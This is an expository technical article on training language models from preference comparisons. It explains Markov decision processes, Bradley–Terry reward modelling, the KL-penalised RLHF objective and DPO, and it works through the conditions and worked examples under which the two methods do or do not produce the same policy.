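# Training on Preference Comparisons and Reinforcement Learning: How the Two Formulations Relate

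## The two formulations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to get high rewards more often. For most of the field's history, a programmer wrote the rule that computes the reward. That works for a board game, where the rules determine who has won, but it works badly for a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, because nobody has a formula for the tact of a reply or the usefulness of a summary. People can still read two replies and say which is better, and developers now train language models on large collections of these judgements.

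A trainer can pose what looks like one task in two ways, by supplying a reward function or by supplying comparisons between complete outputs. The two lead to the same model under some assumptions but not others, and the differences come mostly from details of the definitions.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action in a given state, a reward function that assigns a number to each state-action pair, a distribution over initial states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

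Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The transition function is the physics of the room. The thermostat can influence the temperature but cannot change the physics. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "on below 70, off otherwise". At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings widely. Over many attempts, the actions that earn reward become more probable.

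A trajectory τ is a complete sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h)$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, while with γ = 1 timing makes no difference. Reinforcement learning aims to find the policy π with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]$. The objective is an expectation because both the policy and the transitions may be random. The reward can be zero everywhere except in the final state, and for language models it usually is.

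In current practice the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and the trainer needs to know which way to move them. The policy gradient theorem, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, take as the starting point for most language-model methods, gives the direction. For γ = 1 it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

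where $Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and following the policy from then on. In words: raise the probability of each action in proportion to the return that tends to follow it. The formula never differentiates the reward itself, so the reward can come from anything that outputs a number, including a game's scoreboard, a software test or a second neural network.

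The exact value of $Q_\pi$ is unknown, so it must be estimated. REINFORCE, the oldest estimator, uses the observed return, which is right on average but noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training another network, the critic, to predict the return from each state, and they credit each action with the difference between its return and that prediction. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the actor-critic method behind most early work on language models, also clips each update to keep the policy from changing too much at once.

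### Comparisons and the reward behind them

A comparison is a judgement that one of two trajectories is better than the other. For a language model, the trajectories are normally complete responses to the same prompt. The alternative is to ask people for an absolute score, such as a mark out of ten. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores in tests on synthetic tasks.

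Getting from comparisons back to a reward takes an assumption about how the judgements arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that each trajectory has some underlying return and that the probability of preferring one to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\big)}=\sigma\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big)$$

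Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When two options have equal returns, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the better option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that chess ratings work in the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

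The model allows for judges who disagree with each other, as they often do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the training data's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

To recover the returns, the trainer fits a reward model, a separate network $r_\phi$ that takes a prompt x and a complete response y and outputs a single score. It is usually a language model with a new final layer. Writing $y_w$ for the response that the judge preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss to minimise is

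$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss on that pair is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 higher than the other and rises to 3.05 when it scores 3 lower. Training on this loss is ordinary supervised classification and involves no trial and error. The InstructGPT team collected more comparisons per prompt by having labellers rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

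The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine which score should be zero. The InstructGPT team set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores until the responses written by their labellers averaged zero.

The second stage trains the policy against the fitted scores. Left to itself, such training can drive the policy towards odd text that happens to score well, so the standard objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

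$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the log of the ratio between the trained policy's probability and the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps some randomness in the output and holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are meaningful. In their experiments on style, the penalty was also part of the task, because the judges looked only at style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The drawback is that the best policy under this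 objective is a compromise between reward and resemblance to the reference policy, even when the reward model is perfect.

Fitting a reward model and then optimising this objective by reinforcement learning is two-stage RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### One response seen in two ways

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so we have to choose what counts as an action. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the response is "It is Paris", followed by a special token that ends the text. Suppose also that the reward model scores the complete response at 1.5 and β is 0.1. The rewards below use invented probabilities for the four tokens.

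| Token | Reference probability | Trained probability | KL term | Score | Reward at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.069 | 0 | −0.069 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |
| end of text | 0.60 | 0.48 | +0.022 | 1.5 | 1.522 |

In the token-level view, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define this process formally in *From r to Q*. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the rewards PPO uses, in which the last token receives the whole score and every token has its own small KL term.

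In the bandit view, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and there is one reward. The reference policy gives the response a probability of 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.054. The trained policy gives it 0.1296, which is 2.4 times as much, so the reward is 1.5 − 0.1 × log 2.4 = 1.412. The four rewards in the table add up to the same figure because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

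The agreement depends on γ = 1. With a discount of 0.9, the token-level return would include only 73% of the final score in this example, and less for a longer answer. Training would therefore push the policy towards shorter answers, even though no judge had expressed a preference for them.

The two views rank policies identically but can distribute credit differently. In the bandit view, every token in the response gets the same weight, "It" as much as "Paris". The token-level view without a critic gives almost the same result, because it weights each token by the reward still to come, which here is 1.41, 1.48, 1.48 and 1.52. But if a critic predicts a final score of 0.6 after "It is" and 1.4 after "It is Paris", then "Paris" gets most of the credit. Working out which actions deserve credit for a result is called credit assignment, and two-stage RLHF handles it with an odd mix of the two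 views. Rafailov and colleagues observe that developers fit the reward as though the response were one action and then optimise it token by token.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that the second half of this arrangement is unnecessary. Only the end token carries a real reward and the transitions are deterministic, so the problem is already a bandit problem. They compared a per-token policy gradient that used a learned critic with REINFORCE applied to whole responses, which replaced the critic with a running average of past rewards. With GPT-4 standing in for human judges, the whole-response method had slightly higher win rates in all three comparisons. It scored 70.7% against 70.4% on summaries, and 37.9% against 36.4% and 55.3% against 52.3% on dialogue with two different base models. The models had about 7 billion parameters and wrote short texts, so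 the result is weak evidence about proofs or programs thousands of tokens long, where a critic has to work out which of many more tokens contributed to the reward.

The bandit view also assumes that the policy writes everything in the trajectory. This assumption fails for agents, which are models that call search engines or run code and then read the results. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains that preference training traditionally covers a single step that always ends the episode, whereas an agent takes many steps through an environment that changes in uncertain ways and may give partial rewards along the way. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, treating a whole tool call as one action and keeping the reward at zero until the end of the run.

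For responses to a single prompt, the changes from standard reinforcement learning come to this, largely following Lambert:

| | Standard reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning a language model on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | A function that belongs to the environment | A reward model fitted to comparisons |
| Transitions | The environment's own dynamics, often random | None (bandit view), or appending a token (token-level view) |
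| Horizon | Many steps | One response, counted as one step or as one step per token |
| Discount | Usually below 1 | Usually 1 |
| Starting policy | Random | A pretrained language model |

The difference in the last row explains much of the rest. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible continuations. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this is why noisy estimators such as REINFORCE work well in fine-tuning, even though they had a poor record on language when training began from weak models. Starting from a pretrained model is also the reason for the KL penalty, since a random policy has nothing worth preserving.

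Only the first row can change without affecting the others. A developer can replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which is based on an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or a test passes, and keep the same optimiser. "Reinforcement learning" refers to a way of optimising and "preferences" to a source of information, so the two are not strictly alternatives, and two-stage RLHF uses both.

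### From robots to chatbots

Researchers were training machines on human feedback well before language models worked well. In TAMER, a system from 2009, a person scored an agent's actions as it performed them. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, preference-based reinforcement learning began in 2011, when two groups led by Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng independently proposed inferring the objective from qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours is better. The early problems were small. Akrour's follow-up work used control tasks with four degrees of freedom and assumed a reward that was linear in hand-chosen features. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games.

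Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language. They took a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, showed people four continuations of a passage at a time, and asked them to pick the best. About 5,000 such choices were enough to shift the model's style, and judges preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 choices and worked less well, because the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The researchers suspected that some labellers had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, which the reward model would then have learned to reward.

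InstructGPT applied the same method to GPT-3 in 2022, with a team of about 40 contractors and about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had trained the model with the same method, with slight differences in data collection.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that trains the policy directly on the comparisons with a classification loss instead of reinforcement learning. The paper derives this loss from the KL-penalised objective above. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Much of the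 research since 2023 has tried to explain what reinforcement learning is still useful for, given that DPO addresses the same objective without it.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

Sparsity comes up constantly in that research, in three unrelated senses.

A reward can be sparse in time, meaning that most steps carry none. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes such environments as ones where the signal comes only after a long sequence of specific actions. A standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves through chambers collecting keys and treasure. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) estimates that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps, which gives a learner starting from scratch almost no signal. *Go-Explore* (2019) soon made large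 advances on the game with an algorithm built for such cases. A language model under two-stage RLHF has a milder version of the problem. Every response gets a score, but only at the last token, so the difficulty is assigning credit rather than finding a reward at all. Finding a reward becomes the difficulty again when the score is a pass-or-fail check on a problem that the model never solves.

A reward can also be sparse in features, since a judge may care about only a few of a response's many properties. If d features describe a response and the true reward depends on k of them, the reward is sparse when k is much smaller than d, regardless of how often the reward is given. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) cites an empirical finding that an effective reward model built on the frozen features of a pretrained network can use as few as 4.2% to 7.5% of those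 features. This kind of sparsity affects how many comparisons are needed to learn the reward.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters in the models examined and left the rest effectively unchanged, even though the training procedure included nothing to encourage sparse updates. The changed parameters were spread across nearly all of the network's weight matrices. The paper conjectures that this sparsity comes from training on text close to what the model already produces, and that the KL penalty contributes little to it.

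## Proofs that the two formulations coincide

The proof that two-stage RLHF and DPO can produce the same policy depends on a formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. It assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, perfect optimisation, and a policy flexible enough to represent the best policy. Later theorems relax some of these assumptions, and the equivalence does not always hold.

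### The best policy in closed form

Fix a prompt x and a reward function r, and let the policy be any probability distribution over responses. Because the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's own responses, the whole objective is a single average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

To maximise it, Rafailov and colleagues use a formula that earlier researchers had already derived. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z(x), so that the results add up to 1:

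$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving this equation for r and putting the result into the average turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy.

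Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

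The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. Expected reward rises from 0.70 under the reference policy to 1.35 under the optimal policy, with a KL divergence of 0.32, so the objective is 1.03, which equals log Z. A policy that always gave response C would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, so its objective would be only 0.39. With β = 0.5, the penalty has less weight, and the optimal probability of C rises to 0.80.

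Response B becomes slightly less likely, even though its reward is above the reference policy's average, because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 1.027 here.

The calculation can also be done in reverse. Someone who knew only the two sets of probabilities could compute the last column, then subtract −1.027 from −0.027, and −0.027 from 0.973, to find that B's reward is exactly 1 more than A's and C's is exactly 1 more than B's. The column does not give the rewards themselves, because every entry is 1.027 below the true reward.

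### The DPO loss

In general form, this inversion reads

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute the last term for a real language model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses that are 100 tokens long. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry probability depends on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the same β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it:

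$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big)$$

The unknown reward has disappeared, and the only unknown left is the best policy. DPO replaces it with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, which gives every response an implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

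Training then adjusts θ to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from two-stage RLHF with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. DPO therefore fits a reward model, but one expressed in terms of a policy. It needs no second stage because the policy that defines an implicit reward is already the best policy for that reward.

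Each comparison pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected response's down. The strength of the push is σ(r_rejected − r_preferred), where r is a response's implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the strength is 0.5. It falls to about 0.05 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to about 0.95 when it is 3 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could reduce a model's summaries to the same word repeated over and over.

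In the three-response example, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose C over B 73% of the time. With verdicts in that proportion, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1, as they do under the optimal policy. If every recorded verdict favoured C, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew and never reach a minimum. The proof therefore relies on having data about how often judges disagree, which a dataset with one verdict per pair provides only indirectly, through similar pairs.

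The same paper proves that writing the reward in terms of a policy does not restrict which preferences or optimal policies it can represent. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and have the same optimal policy. Each family of equivalent functions contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref). In the example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) belong to one family, whose member of this form is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973).

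The theorem requires the reference policy to give every response a positive probability, because no finite reward can raise a probability of zero. Neural language models usually meet this requirement, but a positive probability can still be too small to matter in practice. If the reference policy gives a response a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the response's reward has to exceed β log Z(x) by roughly 115β before the optimal policy produces it regularly.

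The formulas also explain why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO, along with that of the rejected ones. Developers had noticed this and found it odd. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference policy equals −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ (−0.33 in the example). Developers commonly produce the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which makes those responses typical of it, so their log-probability has to fall on average. DPO can still widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses as both become less probable. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which no judge has seen.

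### A value for every token

The derivation so far treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues repeat it with each token as an action and get the same loss, but with a new interpretation of the trained model.

Let V*(s) be the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy can achieve from state s onwards. A token is worth its own reward plus the value of the state to which it leads. Applying the closed-form solution to one token at a time gives

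$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

When this equation is summed over the tokens of a response, the intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the final token is zero, so the right-hand side becomes the sum of the rewards minus V*(s₀), the value of the bare prompt. On the left-hand side, the log ratios of the tokens add up to the log ratio of the whole response. V*(s₀) equals β log Z(x) and, like it, cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The result is the DPO loss.

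To see what the individual terms mean, suppose response A above is "No", B is "Yes, perhaps" and C is "Yes, certainly", ignoring punctuation and the end-of-text token. The reference policy then begins with "Yes" half the time, continuing with "perhaps" in 60% of those cases and "certainly" in the other 40%.

| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.50 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
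| Yes | 0.50 | 0.821 | 0.496 |
| perhaps (after "Yes") | 0.60 | 0.356 | −0.523 |
| certainly (after "Yes") | 0.40 | 0.644 | 0.477 |

The reward arrives only at the end of a response, so "Yes" receives no reward. But its log ratio is 0.496, because it moves the text from a state with a value of 1.027 to one with a value of 1.523. "Perhaps" then completes a response with a reward of 1, which is 0.523 less than the value of the state before it. The two log ratios for "Yes, certainly" add up to 0.973, the implicit reward of C. A model trained to the optimum with DPO on comparisons of complete responses would thus also provide a score for each token, which developers could compute without training a critic.

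Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The token-level log ratios changed clearly at both errors and little elsewhere. The researchers describe the test as qualitative, and a few examples cannot establish how reliably a trained model assigns credit. The theorem covers the exact optimum, and how close a model comes to it depends on its training data.

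The derivation also requires that each token fully determine the next state. An agent that runs a search cannot predict the results, so the equation for its actions would contain an expected next value instead of the actual one. The intermediate values would no longer cancel, and the sum would include the chance differences between the actual and expected values.

### When rewards and policies cover the same functions

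A real policy's architecture limits which distributions it can represent. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that two-stage RLHF and direct training can still coincide under such limits. They distinguish global reward models, which read the complete response and output a score, from local ones, which score a response by adding up the log-probabilities that some policy gives to its tokens. Each policy therefore corresponds to one local reward model. The theorems assume that the global and local models available to the trainer represent exactly the same set of functions. This is plausible, since reward models and policies often share an architecture apart from the final layer.

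The simplest theorem has no reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness. It assumes that every candidate reward function is the log-probability of some policy. The first stage of two-stage training chooses the candidate that makes the recorded comparisons most probable, $\log\hat\pi$. The second stage maximises expected $\log\hat\pi$ plus the bonus, which is the same as minimising the KL divergence from $\hat\pi$, so it returns $\hat\pi$. Direct training maximises the same likelihood over the same candidates and gets $\hat\pi$ in one step. The theorem holds for any dataset, however small or unrepresentative, because both methods fit the data in the same way and so make the same mistakes.

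The theorem needs an extra condition when there is a reference policy. The second stage then multiplies the probabilities of $\hat\pi$ by those of the reference, and the architecture may be unable to represent the resulting distribution. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that the best-fitting policies with and without the reference term are both in the policy class.

They also give a more general argument that a reward model cannot help, based on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which states that processing a dataset cannot increase the information it carries about its source. A reward model is a processed version of the comparisons, so its scores for the policy's new responses contain no new human judgements. Using a reward model can therefore lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any. Sampling responses is not necessary in principle,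 because the fitted reward already determines the optimal policy and a sufficiently powerful computer could work it out directly.

The argument is correct but limited in two ways. It compares methods that start from the same comparisons, so it does not apply when the reward comes from a test suite or when judges label fresh responses during training. It also concerns how much information the data contain, not how easily a learner can use it. Swamy and colleagues give the analogy of sudoku, where filling in more squares makes a puzzle easier even if the original squares already determine the solution.

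In their experiments, training a reward model and then training on fresh outputs beat direct training, even though the set-up was close to that of the theorems. They favour the explanation that the reward is often simpler than the policy. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. They prove a third theorem to make this idea precise. If the trainer considers only simple reward functions, two-stage RLHF gives the same result as direct training restricted to the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, provided that neither step leads outside its class. On this account, the reward model helps by shrinking the set of policies that the trainer has to search. Nobody knows a convenient way to impose the same restriction on DPO directly.

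### When a model class is too small

Two-stage RLHF and DPO can produce different policies when one model class is misspecified, meaning that the reward class lacks the true reward or the policy class lacks the best policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the methods on the KL-penalised objective under the true reward, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Its proofs use a problem with three actions. Actions 1 and 2 are equally good, action 3 is bad, and the reference policy chooses each a third of the time.

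The restriction comes from the features a model uses to describe the actions. Action 3's features are exactly halfway between those of the other two actions, so any score that is linear in the features must give action 3 the average of their scores. A trainer can impose this restriction on the reward model, on the policy's log-probabilities, on both or on neither. The table gives the results when the good actions have a reward of 12, the bad one has a reward of 0, and β is 1. For a misspecified policy in the table, the log-probabilities of actions 1 and 2 also cannot differ by more than 4.

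| Reward models | Policies | Two-stage RLHF | DPO | General theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | 11.6 | 11.6 | Equal |
| Adequate | Misspecified | 9.9 | 8.0 | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good |
| Misspecified | Adequate | 8.0 | 11.6 | DPO is at least as good |
| Misspecified | Misspecified | 8.0 | 8.0 | Equal if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

When both classes are adequate, each method finds the best policy, which almost never chooses action 3, but the two may reach it by different paths. Online DPO, which collects comparisons of fresh outputs from the model being trained, can follow nearly the same path as reinforcement learning if it draws its pairs in a particular way. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large.

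If only the policy is misspecified, it cannot make action 3 less likely than both of the others. The best it can do is heavily favour one good action, for instance by choosing action 1 87% of the time, action 2 2% of the time and action 3 12% of the time. Two-stage RLHF finds this solution because its learned reward is the same for actions 1 and 2, so neglecting one of them only increases the KL divergence. DPO instead fits the policy directly to all the comparisons. Judges split evenly between actions 1 and 2, and almost always choose either of them over action 3. Any change that makes action 1 more likely than action 3 makes action 2 less likely than action 3 by the same factor, which raises the logistic loss on one comparison more than it lowers it on the other. DPO therefore leaves all three actions equally likely and takes the bad one a third of the time. Online DPO reaches the same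 policy, even with the way of drawing pairs that brings it closest to reinforcement learning.

If only the reward model is misspecified, the same balancing happens one stage earlier, when the reward model is fitted. The best linear fit gives all three actions the same score, and reinforcement learning on a constant reward returns the reference policy. DPO avoids the problem because its flexible policy can represent the preferences directly. This case matters in practice because developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

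When both classes are misspecified and cover the same functions, two-stage RLHF and ordinary DPO fit the same flawed reward and produce the same policy. Online DPO can do better than either. If the three rewards are 24, 12 and 0, ordinary DPO reaches a policy value of about 15.6, while online DPO reaches 20.3 because it concentrates on the responses that the current policy tends to produce. The comparison is somewhat uneven because online DPO gets preference labels on new pairs, which the other two methods never see.

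When both classes are misspecified in different ways, neither approach is always better. The paper constructs examples in both directions for a richer reward class and for a richer policy class, and some of them depend on coincidences. In one, the reward model wrongly ranks one good action far above the other, and this error happens to steer the policy away from the bad action. In another, a richer reward class makes two-stage RLHF worse, but only by about five millionths. These examples rule out a general theorem, but they do not show how often real models resemble them.

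In all four cases, each method ends with the best available policy for the reward it has learned, which is explicit in two-stage RLHF and implicit in DPO, so the method that learns the better reward produces the better policy. The token-level result suggests that learning is usually harder for DPO, because its policy has to represent the value of every token, while a reward model only has to approximate the true reward of a complete response. The token values also depend on the reference policy. In the "Yes" example, the state after "Yes" was worth 1.523, but with the same rewards it would have been worth 1.159 if the reference had continued with "perhaps" 90% of the time instead of 60%. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* argues that a policy is therefore more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, and separately proves that DPO can need more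 comparisons even when neither is misspecified. Its small experiments with GPT-2 agree with the directions in the table.

### When the reference policy prefers the worse response

Even where the equivalence holds, the shared optimum may not be what a developer expects. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the reference policy gives the worse one with probability 0.9 and the better one with probability 0.1. The better response's reward is higher by 1, and β is 1. The closed-form solution multiplies the odds of the better response by e, from 0.11 to 0.30. Its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.23, so the optimal policy still gives the worse response 77% of the time.

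Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the general condition. The optimal policy prefers the better response only if

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In the example, the left-hand side is −2.20 and the right-hand side is −1, so the condition fails. It would hold if the reward difference exceeded 2.20 or if β were below 0.46.

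Yang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that DPO and two-stage RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if every pair in the data satisfies this inequality, but the example does not support this. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer the better response 73% of the time, and the DPO loss on their verdicts is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1. That happens when the better response has a probability of 0.23, which is also its probability under two-stage RLHF. The substitution behind DPO is an algebraic identity, so it holds whichever response is more probable under the optimal policy. The inequality is better understood as the condition under which both methods give the higher probability to the response the judges usually prefer.

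The paper's more useful warning is that the DPO loss can fall a long way before the policy prefers the right response, because the loss measures how far the policy has moved relative to the reference. If every recorded verdict in the example favours the better response, the loss starts at 0.69 and has dropped to 0.11 by the time the two responses are equally likely. Over the same stretch, the factor that scales the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Yang and colleagues argue that policies can become trapped before they reach that point. With unanimous verdicts the gradient never reaches zero or changes direction, so "slowed" is more accurate than "trapped", but a developer who stopped training because the loss looked low could still release a model that usually gives the worse answer.

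Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for ranking the preferred response first. In the loss, this term becomes a margin that the preferred response must exceed, which is larger when the reference policy gives either response a low probability. In the example, a weight of about 0.11 on the new term ties the two responses, and any larger weight puts the better one first. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, against 28.9% for DPO. The gain comes from changing the objective, so the resulting policy no longer optimizes the original trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference.

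## What comparisons leave undetermined and what they can express

Two-stage RLHF and DPO both learn a reward from comparisons, and some features of that reward stay undetermined however many judgements a developer collects. The simplest is a constant for each prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy, so scores for different prompts have no common zero. A developer who discards every answer below a fixed score, or who takes a low average on medical questions as a sign of weakness in medicine, is assuming a common zero that the comparisons don't provide.

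### How a total divides among the steps

Comparisons of complete trajectories depend only on their returns. Suppose a robot makes tea in three steps. It fills the kettle, then boils the water or leaves it cold, then pours. The table gives two reward functions for the task, with γ = 1.

| Trajectory | Step rewards, version 1 | Step rewards, version 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill, boil, pour into the cup | 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
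| Fill, leave cold, pour into the cup | 0, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1 |
| Fill, boil, spill | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −2 | 0 |

Bradley–Terry judges prefer hot tea to cold tea 88% of the time and cold tea to a spill 73% of the time, whether filling the kettle is worth 1 or 0. Even unlimited comparisons therefore could not determine which value is correct.

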